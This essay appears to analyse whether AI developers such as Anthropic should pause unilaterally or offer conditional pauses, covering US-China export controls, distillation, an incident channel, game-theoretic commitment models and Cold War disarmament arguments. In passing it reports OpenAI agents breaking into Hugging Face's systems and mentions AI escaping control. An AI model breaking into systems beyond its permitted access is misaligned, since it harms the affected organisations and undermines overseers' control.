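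Amodei defends the lead by arguing that developers wouldn't dare to slow down without it, and he may well be right. A six-week delay would frighten a company that is only a few weeks ahead of its rivals. But the controls that make a pause safer for Americans also make it less convincing to the Chinese, and a longer lead strengthens both effects.

Anthropic could separate the two by withdrawing its support for the controls. That would give up something Chinese officials care about, unlike a delay in pretraining. But the company cannot lift the controls, so withdrawing support would anger Washington and probably change nothing in Beijing. Only the US government could offer to relax them. It kept chips out of the discussion when it proposed an AI alert system to China in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

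### Whether any Chinese company slowed down in reply

Some Chinese developers slowed down in the autumn of 2026. According to EconoTimes, Tencent said in November that its next AI model would be late and that development would slow. Z.AI also postponed a release. Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and planned to train its next model on Chinese chips.

The evidence suggests that a shortage of chips caused the delays, not Anthropic's example. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed American export controls, and Z.AI's postponement was reportedly due to the latest restrictions. All this was public by 27 November, three days before Amodei's second essay. Alibaba also expected its cloud business to return to its earlier growth in 2028, which suggests it had not decided that AI was moving too fast.

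If China slowed down in reply to an American pause, a Chinese company would postpone a training run it had the chips for, or a ministry would tell several companies to wait. Somebody would probably mention the American pause, since a reply achieves little if the other side doesn't notice it.

Even then, Americans might not believe it. A Chinese company that postponed a model out of caution would look just like one that couldn't get enough processors. Anthropic faced similar suspicion when some people took its delay for an ordinary gap between runs. US export controls make a shortage a plausible explanation for a Chinese delay, so they make it harder for Chinese companies to show restraint even if they want to.

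The shortage is partial. A researcher quoted by EconoTimes said China's domestic AI computing came in roughly equal parts from Chinese-made chips, legally imported chips and chips obtained by evading the rules. Smuggling seemed to decline after mid-2025, though the smugglers may just have become better at hiding it. Sun expected the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies install better Nvidia chips. If it does, the Chinese will have less reason to trust American restraint, even though the Americans will have more room for it.

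### What a follower takes from the leader

A leader's pause can slow a follower even if the follower doesn't trust the leader at all, because the follower relies partly on the leader's work. When a developer publishes a method, others can skip the experiments that failed, and when it releases weights, they can start from a finished model.

Distillation also saves followers work, because they can train on the leader's answers instead of repeating the research behind them. In February, according to The Decoder, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

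A distiller can copy a model only once it has access to it, so the release date matters more to it than the training date. This reverses the usual ranking of the forms of restraint. Withholding Mythos Preview from general sale gave American competitors little reason to relax, but it prevented anyone from opening an ordinary account and copying the model. The six-week pretraining delay doesn't affect a distiller until the new model's original release date. The 14-day waiting period may not affect it at all, since Anthropic can sell a model while its own researchers wait.

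Chinese developers have skills of their own. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that the chip shortage has forced them to find engineering and algorithmic ways to get more from fewer machines. They would keep that ability if the Americans paused. *America First*, a Substack essay, comes close to the view that Chinese companies rely wholly on copying, in which case they would stall just behind the Americans and could never pull ahead. It asserts that only one country can produce a frontier model and raises the question of whether the United States could slow down alone.

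Restraint would still help a great deal if Chinese developers depended only partly on copying American work. In the earlier example, the Americans were nine months ahead, halved their pace and gained nine months. If Chinese developers had less to copy and slowed to three quarters of their full speed, the gap would last 36 months and the Americans would gain 18. If the Chinese slowed to half speed, the gap would never close. These speeds are illustrative, but Amodei's limit on restraint depends heavily on the actual speeds.

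Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can distill models or steal weights and secrets, and he also wants developers to use a slower pace to improve security. That makes sense, and better security would slow the followers at first. But a company that can no longer copy the leader has to do its own research, and its pace then stops depending on the leader's. So the better American companies become at preventing copying, the less a later American pause will slow Chinese developers.

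American customers also depend somewhat on Chinese developers. Qi quotes JPMorgan's view that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to the best American models while being free to download and much cheaper to run. EconoTimes reports that both companies have supplied models to clients in the United States. If American developers held back their releases for long, some customers could switch to Chinese models, so Chinese companies could profit from the pause without taking the lead.

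### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments can tell each other things that companies can't. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, which was expected to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York an alert system for AI incidents. By the end of Xi's state visit five days later, the two governments had agreed to create a communication channel for such incidents and to hold further talks in November, as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports.

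The agreement is thin. The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments didn't even use the same name for the talks, which the White House called a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese called an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either government quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. The countries would also compare how they review advanced models before deployment. A week later, public statements still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

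Some experts think a modest arrangement is most likely to succeed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised both sides to exchange technical practices in areas such as cybersecurity and weapons, without negotiating limits or discussing export controls. A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, objected that the United States was shaping much of the agenda and warned that strategic competition could overshadow the talks. It also said that communication had become even more important after an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face's systems.

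A warning line could prevent a dangerous mistake. If a swarm of American AI agents accidentally attacked Chinese computers, Chinese officials would need to learn quickly that the attack wasn't deliberate. The hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963 served a similar purpose without limiting any weapons. Nothing the American and Chinese governments have announced obliges either of them to slow AI development, or to tell the other when one of its companies slows down.

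If the American and Chinese governments wanted to, they could use the channel between them to discuss a developer's restraint. An American official could confirm to a Chinese counterpart that the developer had stopped a training run and explain why, which would carry more weight than an essay on the developer's website. But the official would be speaking for a government that wants to stay ahead of China, and would first need to find out from the company whether the pause was real.

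## Going first or offering to stop if others do

Officials in Washington and Beijing could use their new channel to discuss a pause, but someone would have to pause first or offer to. The argument for going first dates back at least to the Cold War. According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article from that period, supporters of unilateral disarmament believed that fear and old antagonisms made a negotiated deal impossible, so one side had to go first. They accepted that this was risky but thought continuing to arm was riskier.

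### Five premises

Applied to AI companies, the argument needs five premises:

1. Racing makes a catastrophe more likely.
2. Rivals race partly because they fear being left behind.
3. A believable act of restraint would reduce that fear.
4. Less fearful rivals would slow down.
5. The gain in safety would be worth more than the position the developer gives up.

People who reject the premise about danger can object that delay would postpone AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down. A six-week delay would postpone each cure by about six weeks, while a catastrophe could end the research altogether. This is a good reply for a short delay, but it weakens as the delay grows.

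Fear may also matter less than money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) links roughly 40% of the stock market to hopes for AI, and executives under that much pressure would probably race even if they felt safe from competitors. In Gan's model, too, the prize for winning explained most of the speed. But 1,386 employees of frontier developers have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The argument requires only that fear be part of the motive, and it probably is, though most signatories don't set their companies' budgets.

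A pause by one company may do little to calm a rival that has several competitors. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of overtaking it this year. The chance that at least one will do so is 59%. If one of the four stops and everyone believes it, the chance falls only to 49%. A pause by a leading developer would matter more. If the rival that stopped had started with a 50% chance, its pause would have cut the total from 74% to 49%, though the company would still face nearly even odds of being overtaken.

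A calmer rival might also use the chance to get ahead. The economist Christian Catalini wondered why China would hold back just because American companies did, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. One answer is that racing is expensive and frightening, so some companies may be glad of a reason to slow down. Altman said that the July break-in by OpenAI's agents was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios, and OpenAI stopped some training because of it. But OpenAI was afraid of its own models, which doesn't show that it would slow down if it became less afraid of Anthropic.

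### The replacement argument

The premise about gain and loss is the hardest to defend, because a careful developer that stops may hand the lead to a careless one. Amodei founded Anthropic on the belief that a company that built AI carefully could make the total risk smaller than it would be without the company. If he is right, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by leaving the race. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the companies calling for a slowdown, "They could just stop". The usual reply is that less careful developers would then take their place.

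The strength of this reply depends on the probabilities involved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of a good outcome is 0.8 if the careful developer reaches powerful AI first, 0.6 if another company does, and 0.95 after a mutual slowdown. Let *p* be the probability that stopping brings about a mutual slowdown, and assume that if it doesn't, another company reaches powerful AI first.

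If the careful developer would certainly have won the race, racing leads to a good outcome with probability 0.8. Stopping leads to one with probability 0.95*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 0.35*p*, so stopping is better when *p* is above about 0.57.

No frontier developer is certain to win. If this one has a 40% chance, racing gives a good outcome with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.68. Stopping is better if 0.6 + 0.35*p* is more than 0.68, which requires *p* to be above about 0.23. In general, the threshold is the developer's chance of winning times the amount its care adds to the chance of a good outcome, divided by the improvement a mutual slowdown offers over a rival's victory. A company in the middle of the field therefore needs much less confidence in its influence than a clear leader does, although the leader's restraint is more likely to influence rivals.

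The result also depends heavily on how much safer the careful developer really is.

| Good outcome if the careful developer wins | Good outcome if another wins | Threshold if it would surely win | Threshold if it has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6 | Stopping never pays | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

One reader of StanislavKrym's post guessed that Amodei puts the risk of doom below 1% if his company reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. Someone who believed that would be in the top row and would rather win than have everyone slow down. Most companies probably think they belong near the top, which is a reason to distrust the argument when a company makes it about itself.

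American companies often fear that if they stop, a Chinese developer will take their place. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says the grave danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide everything. If nobody could control such a system, who built it would matter less, and the threshold would fall towards zero.

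A developer can roughly estimate *p* by multiplying the chances that each premise about its rivals holds. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that its rivals race largely from fear, a 60% chance that its restraint would then calm them, and a 60% chance that they would then slow down. The product is 22%, just short of the 23% needed to justify stopping. At 70% each, the product is 34% and stopping looks worthwhile, but nobody can estimate these chances well enough to tell 60% from 70%.

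The model leaves out how a failed attempt would change the race. With one competitor gone, the others might feel safe enough to take more care. If that raised their chance of a good outcome from 0.6 to 0.65, the threshold for a developer with a 40% chance of winning would fall to 0.10. But they would also lose the departing company's safety research and its example. If their chance of a good outcome fell to 0.55 as a result, the threshold would rise to about 0.33. The model also assumes that a mutual slowdown lasts and that researchers use the time well. It treats stopping as final, but a developer could stop for a month, watch its rivals and start again.

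### Promises that depend on the other side

A conditional promise avoids most of this gamble. If a developer offers to stop once its rivals do and they refuse, it keeps racing and still gets 0.68. If they accept, it gets 0.95, so it gains from any chance of acceptance. A rival that joins and then cheats can exploit the developer only until someone notices.

Going first has to be compared with offering to stop if others do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that rivals would accept the offer, which raises the chance of a good outcome from 68% to about 71%. Stopping completely instead is better only if it has at least a 31% chance of bringing about a mutual slowdown. A short delay combined with the same offer would need to influence rivals much less. If the delay cut the developer's chance of winning from 40% to 35%, it would be worth it if it raised the chance of acceptance from 10% to just over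 13%. Kennedy's promise on nuclear tests worked somewhat like this, since it took effect at once but depended on other countries' conduct.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, worked out how much conditional promises can achieve in theory. In their example, a divorcing couple face a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Either spouse can also act without a lawyer.

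Two AI companies could make promises that work like the flexible lawyers. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each company gets 4 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 5 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. If both make the flexible promise, both hold back and get 4. If one races instead, the other's promise commits it to racing too, so the first company gets 2 rather than 5. Neither has a reason to race, because that would leave it with less than the 4 it gets by holding back.

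But a company that makes the flexible promise also races against one that holds back unconditionally, because racing earns it 5 instead of 4. A developer that pauses whatever its rivals do therefore takes away their reason to make the promise. This is a serious argument against going first if rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't apply in an assurance game, where a rival that expects the developer to hold back would rather do the same.

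Kalai and colleagues prove a much more general result. For any game in which two players each have a finite number of options, a single set of voluntary conditional promises can support every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Two players can therefore use such promises to cooperate in any prisoner's dilemma, even if they play it only once. The same method works with more than two players if the others can coordinate to punish a player who defects.

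Careless wording can make conditional promises useless. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two players each promise to do whatever the other does, both could cooperate or both could defect without breaking their word. Similarly, two AI companies could tell each other "We will stop if you stop" and keep racing for years, each waiting for the other to stop first.

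The paper's solution is to make each company's promise depend on the other's promise, not on what the other later does. A company could promise to stop training on 1 March if its rival has signed the same text by then. Once both have signed, neither can claim to be waiting for the other. Somebody still has to propose the text, though. If both companies choose the tough lawyer, neither gains by switching alone, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that anyone will reach it. Kalai and colleagues expect that parties who can talk will usually settle on the same contract. American AI companies may find it hard even to talk, because antitrust law makes such conversations risky.

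The theory also assumes that everyone can see the promises, that the promises are carried out automatically, and that each player knows what the other stands to gain. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) proves that when players have private information, conditional promises can reach only outcomes that give nobody a reason to misrepresent what they know. For example, a company that had secretly found a much better training method might claim to be behind and demand easy terms. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* suggests addressing this by having players also promise to reveal private information on certain conditions. Two developers could each let an evaluator see their unreleased models if the other did too.

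A developer that offers to stop if others do has to choose which companies must agree. If it leaves out an important rival, that rival can continue alone, but each company it adds can block the whole arrangement. If each company is 90% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all of them sign is 73% for three companies and 53% for six. Adding a Chinese company that is only 20% likely to sign lowers the chance that all seven sign to 11%. The developer could require fewer companies to sign, such as five of the seven, but it would then have to accept that two might continue.

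A conditional offer also reveals little about the intentions of the company making it. An opportunistic company that is sure China will refuse can promise to stop if China stops, expecting never to have to. Going first is better evidence of a company's intentions because the company gives something up whether or not anyone responds.

Restraint without an agreement still needs terms and inspection. In the 1980s Kenneth Adelman, the director of the American arms control agency, suggested that the superpowers could restrain themselves without treaties. A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that most objections to arms agreements apply "many times over" to informal restraint, since neither side would know exactly what the other had committed to, whether their steps were equal or how to check them. A rival that wants to reciprocate Anthropic's six-week delay has the same problem, because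 nobody has said what an equal step would be.

### What leaders have offered and campaigners have asked for

No frontier developer is known to have made a full conditional commitment, with named rivals, a date and a way to check compliance. Some of their leaders have come close in conversation. Campaigners quoted by SFist (2026) say that Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Amodei said there that he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. That condition matters because two people who know each other can agree far more easily than seven companies in two countries. But the race has never had only two companies in it, so his remark committed him to nothing.

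Campaigners have tried to turn such remarks into promises. In February more than 300 people marched in London to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, according to PauseAI (2026). PauseAI, one of the organisers, saw this as a step towards binding international rules. In March another group asked the executives whether they would pause if every other major AI company in the world did. SFist noted that this would require all the Chinese companies to agree. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in San Francisco on 11 July. They would demand that each company commit to stop developing more powerful models if the other major companies, and China, did the same.

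An executive could accept that demand without much risk of having to stop soon, which makes it easier to win but less valuable. Still, a company that had made the promise could no longer use its rivals' behaviour as a reason for racing once they had agreed to stop, and campaigners could show its signed promise to other companies.

The companies have mostly asked governments to arrange a pause or slowdown. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. Altman said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter. The letter doesn't ask any company to stop, and one signatory commented that pacing would work only if countries did it together.

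Employees could act without waiting for their managers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a set number of months if a minimum number of people at every frontier developer sign. Signatories could take leave, or turn up and work only on safety. A website would publish the number of signatures at each organisation, without naming the organisations, to show how close the pledge was to taking effect. Nobody would have to stop until enough others had signed, which would reduce the problem of everyone waiting for someone else to go first. But the pledge would never take effect if engineers at even one company refused to sign or were too afraid of their government to do so.

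*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a promise to pause that depends on evidence of danger rather than on rivals' goodwill. Whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would resume once they had studied the danger and taken precautions. A company would find it hard to exploit this rule by waiting, since the same test result would stop everyone. However, a developer would have a strong reason not to report a failure, and Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that the results would often be ambiguous.

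### Pausing before the talks with China or after them

People who want governments to act also disagree about who should start. Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project would prefer the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

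Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He warns that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, and he believes that AI offers great benefits and that developers can build it safely. He would negotiate with China while development continues. According to ABC News, the easiest agreement he has in mind would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have countries test models before release, and a harder one still would limit how fast AI improves itself. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

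They differ partly over how long safety will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Its forecasters also doubt that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. They think it would not be much safer for a careful developer to win than for anyone else to, so giving up the lead would sacrifice little. Amodei accepts the same logic in an extreme case, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

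The main difficulty with pausing first is that the pause uses up the lead. If the United States is nine months ahead and pauses for six months of talks while Chinese companies continue at full speed, its lead will be three months when the talks end. A Chinese government that wanted to win would therefore have a strong reason to prolong the talks. American negotiators would need a deadline, and someone would have to judge in time whether China was negotiating in good faith. Amodei's approach has no such deadline, but the United States would be proposing restraint while still racing, and commentators in China's state press already suspect that such proposals are meant to contain China.

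America's advantage in computing power makes a pause less dangerous than the calculation suggests. Parrack estimates that a leading American company would work about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart at equal capability, so at full speed it could make up six lost months in about seven. But it would have to race to do so, which the pause was meant to prevent. If one company paused alone, its American competitors would overtake it long before any talks finished, so the sequence makes sense only as a national policy.

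### Whether rivals' recklessness is an excuse

The arguments so far judge the decision by its consequences, but some people think a company may not expose everyone to a grave risk merely because somebody else would if it didn't. A factory owner who poisons a river can't excuse it by pointing out that the factory upstream was about to do the same.

Philosophers argued about a similar question during the Cold War. In 1982 Douglas Lackey published a case for unilateral American nuclear disarmament, which he summarises in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985). He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. Judged by lives lost, deterrence is therefore better only if a two-sided war under it is less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack after disarmament. For example, if the chance of an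 attack on a disarmed country were 15%, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 1%, which Lackey didn't believe it could do.

Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka published replies in 1983, and Lackey answered both in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). Many critics of disarmament worried about nuclear blackmail, which a count of deaths leaves out. Others doubted that anyone knew the probabilities well enough to multiply them by casualties. On one such view, even a utilitarian could accept deterrence, because a country may reasonably choose a small risk of a terrible disaster over a larger risk of a lesser one.

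In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) broadened the argument by counting people not yet born. He held that nuclear war would be a far greater evil than Soviet domination, above all because it could prevent future generations from existing. He argued that disarmament would make war less likely and domination more likely, but wouldn't raise the chance of domination by much more than it lowered the chance of war. He concluded that unilateral disarmament was better than the deterrence of his day, though not necessarily the best policy, since a much smaller arsenal might have been better than either. AI developers also have intermediate options between racing and stopping, such as a cap on research computing or a long waiting period.

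The consequences favour unilateral restraint less strongly in AI than Lackey and McMahan thought they did for nuclear weapons. If the United States had disarmed, it could no longer have taken part in a two-sided nuclear war, so its decision would have removed the worst danger whatever the Soviet Union did. A developer that stops training removes only the danger from its own models, and it would still suffer along with everyone else if another company's AI escaped control.

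Lackey's later argument, in *Immoral Risks*, doesn't depend on that comparison. It draws on the idea that imposing a risk is fair when people impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do. By his count, the countries that practised nuclear deterrence held only a third of the world's population. The rest bore the risk but couldn't impose a similar one in return. The AI case is even less reciprocal, since a few companies make the decisions and nearly everyone alive is exposed. One of StanislavKrym's readers says that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of doom at 15 to 25%.

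Anthropic's defenders can reply that the factory owner only adds poison, whereas the company claims to reduce the total danger. They can compare it to someone who takes the wheel of a runaway bus from a worse driver, which does the passengers no wrong. That reply is fair if the claim is true, but Anthropic profits from the claim and is judging its own conduct. Lackey rejected a similar defense of the United States, which some people credited with making the world safer by not starting a preventive nuclear war. He wrote that a driver who stays sober is only doing his duty and earns no special credit.

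A developer that takes the fairness objection seriously has a reason, unrelated to signalling, to want binding law. Under such a law, voters and legislators, at least in the developer's own country, could decide how much risk it may impose on them instead of relying on its opinion of its competitors.
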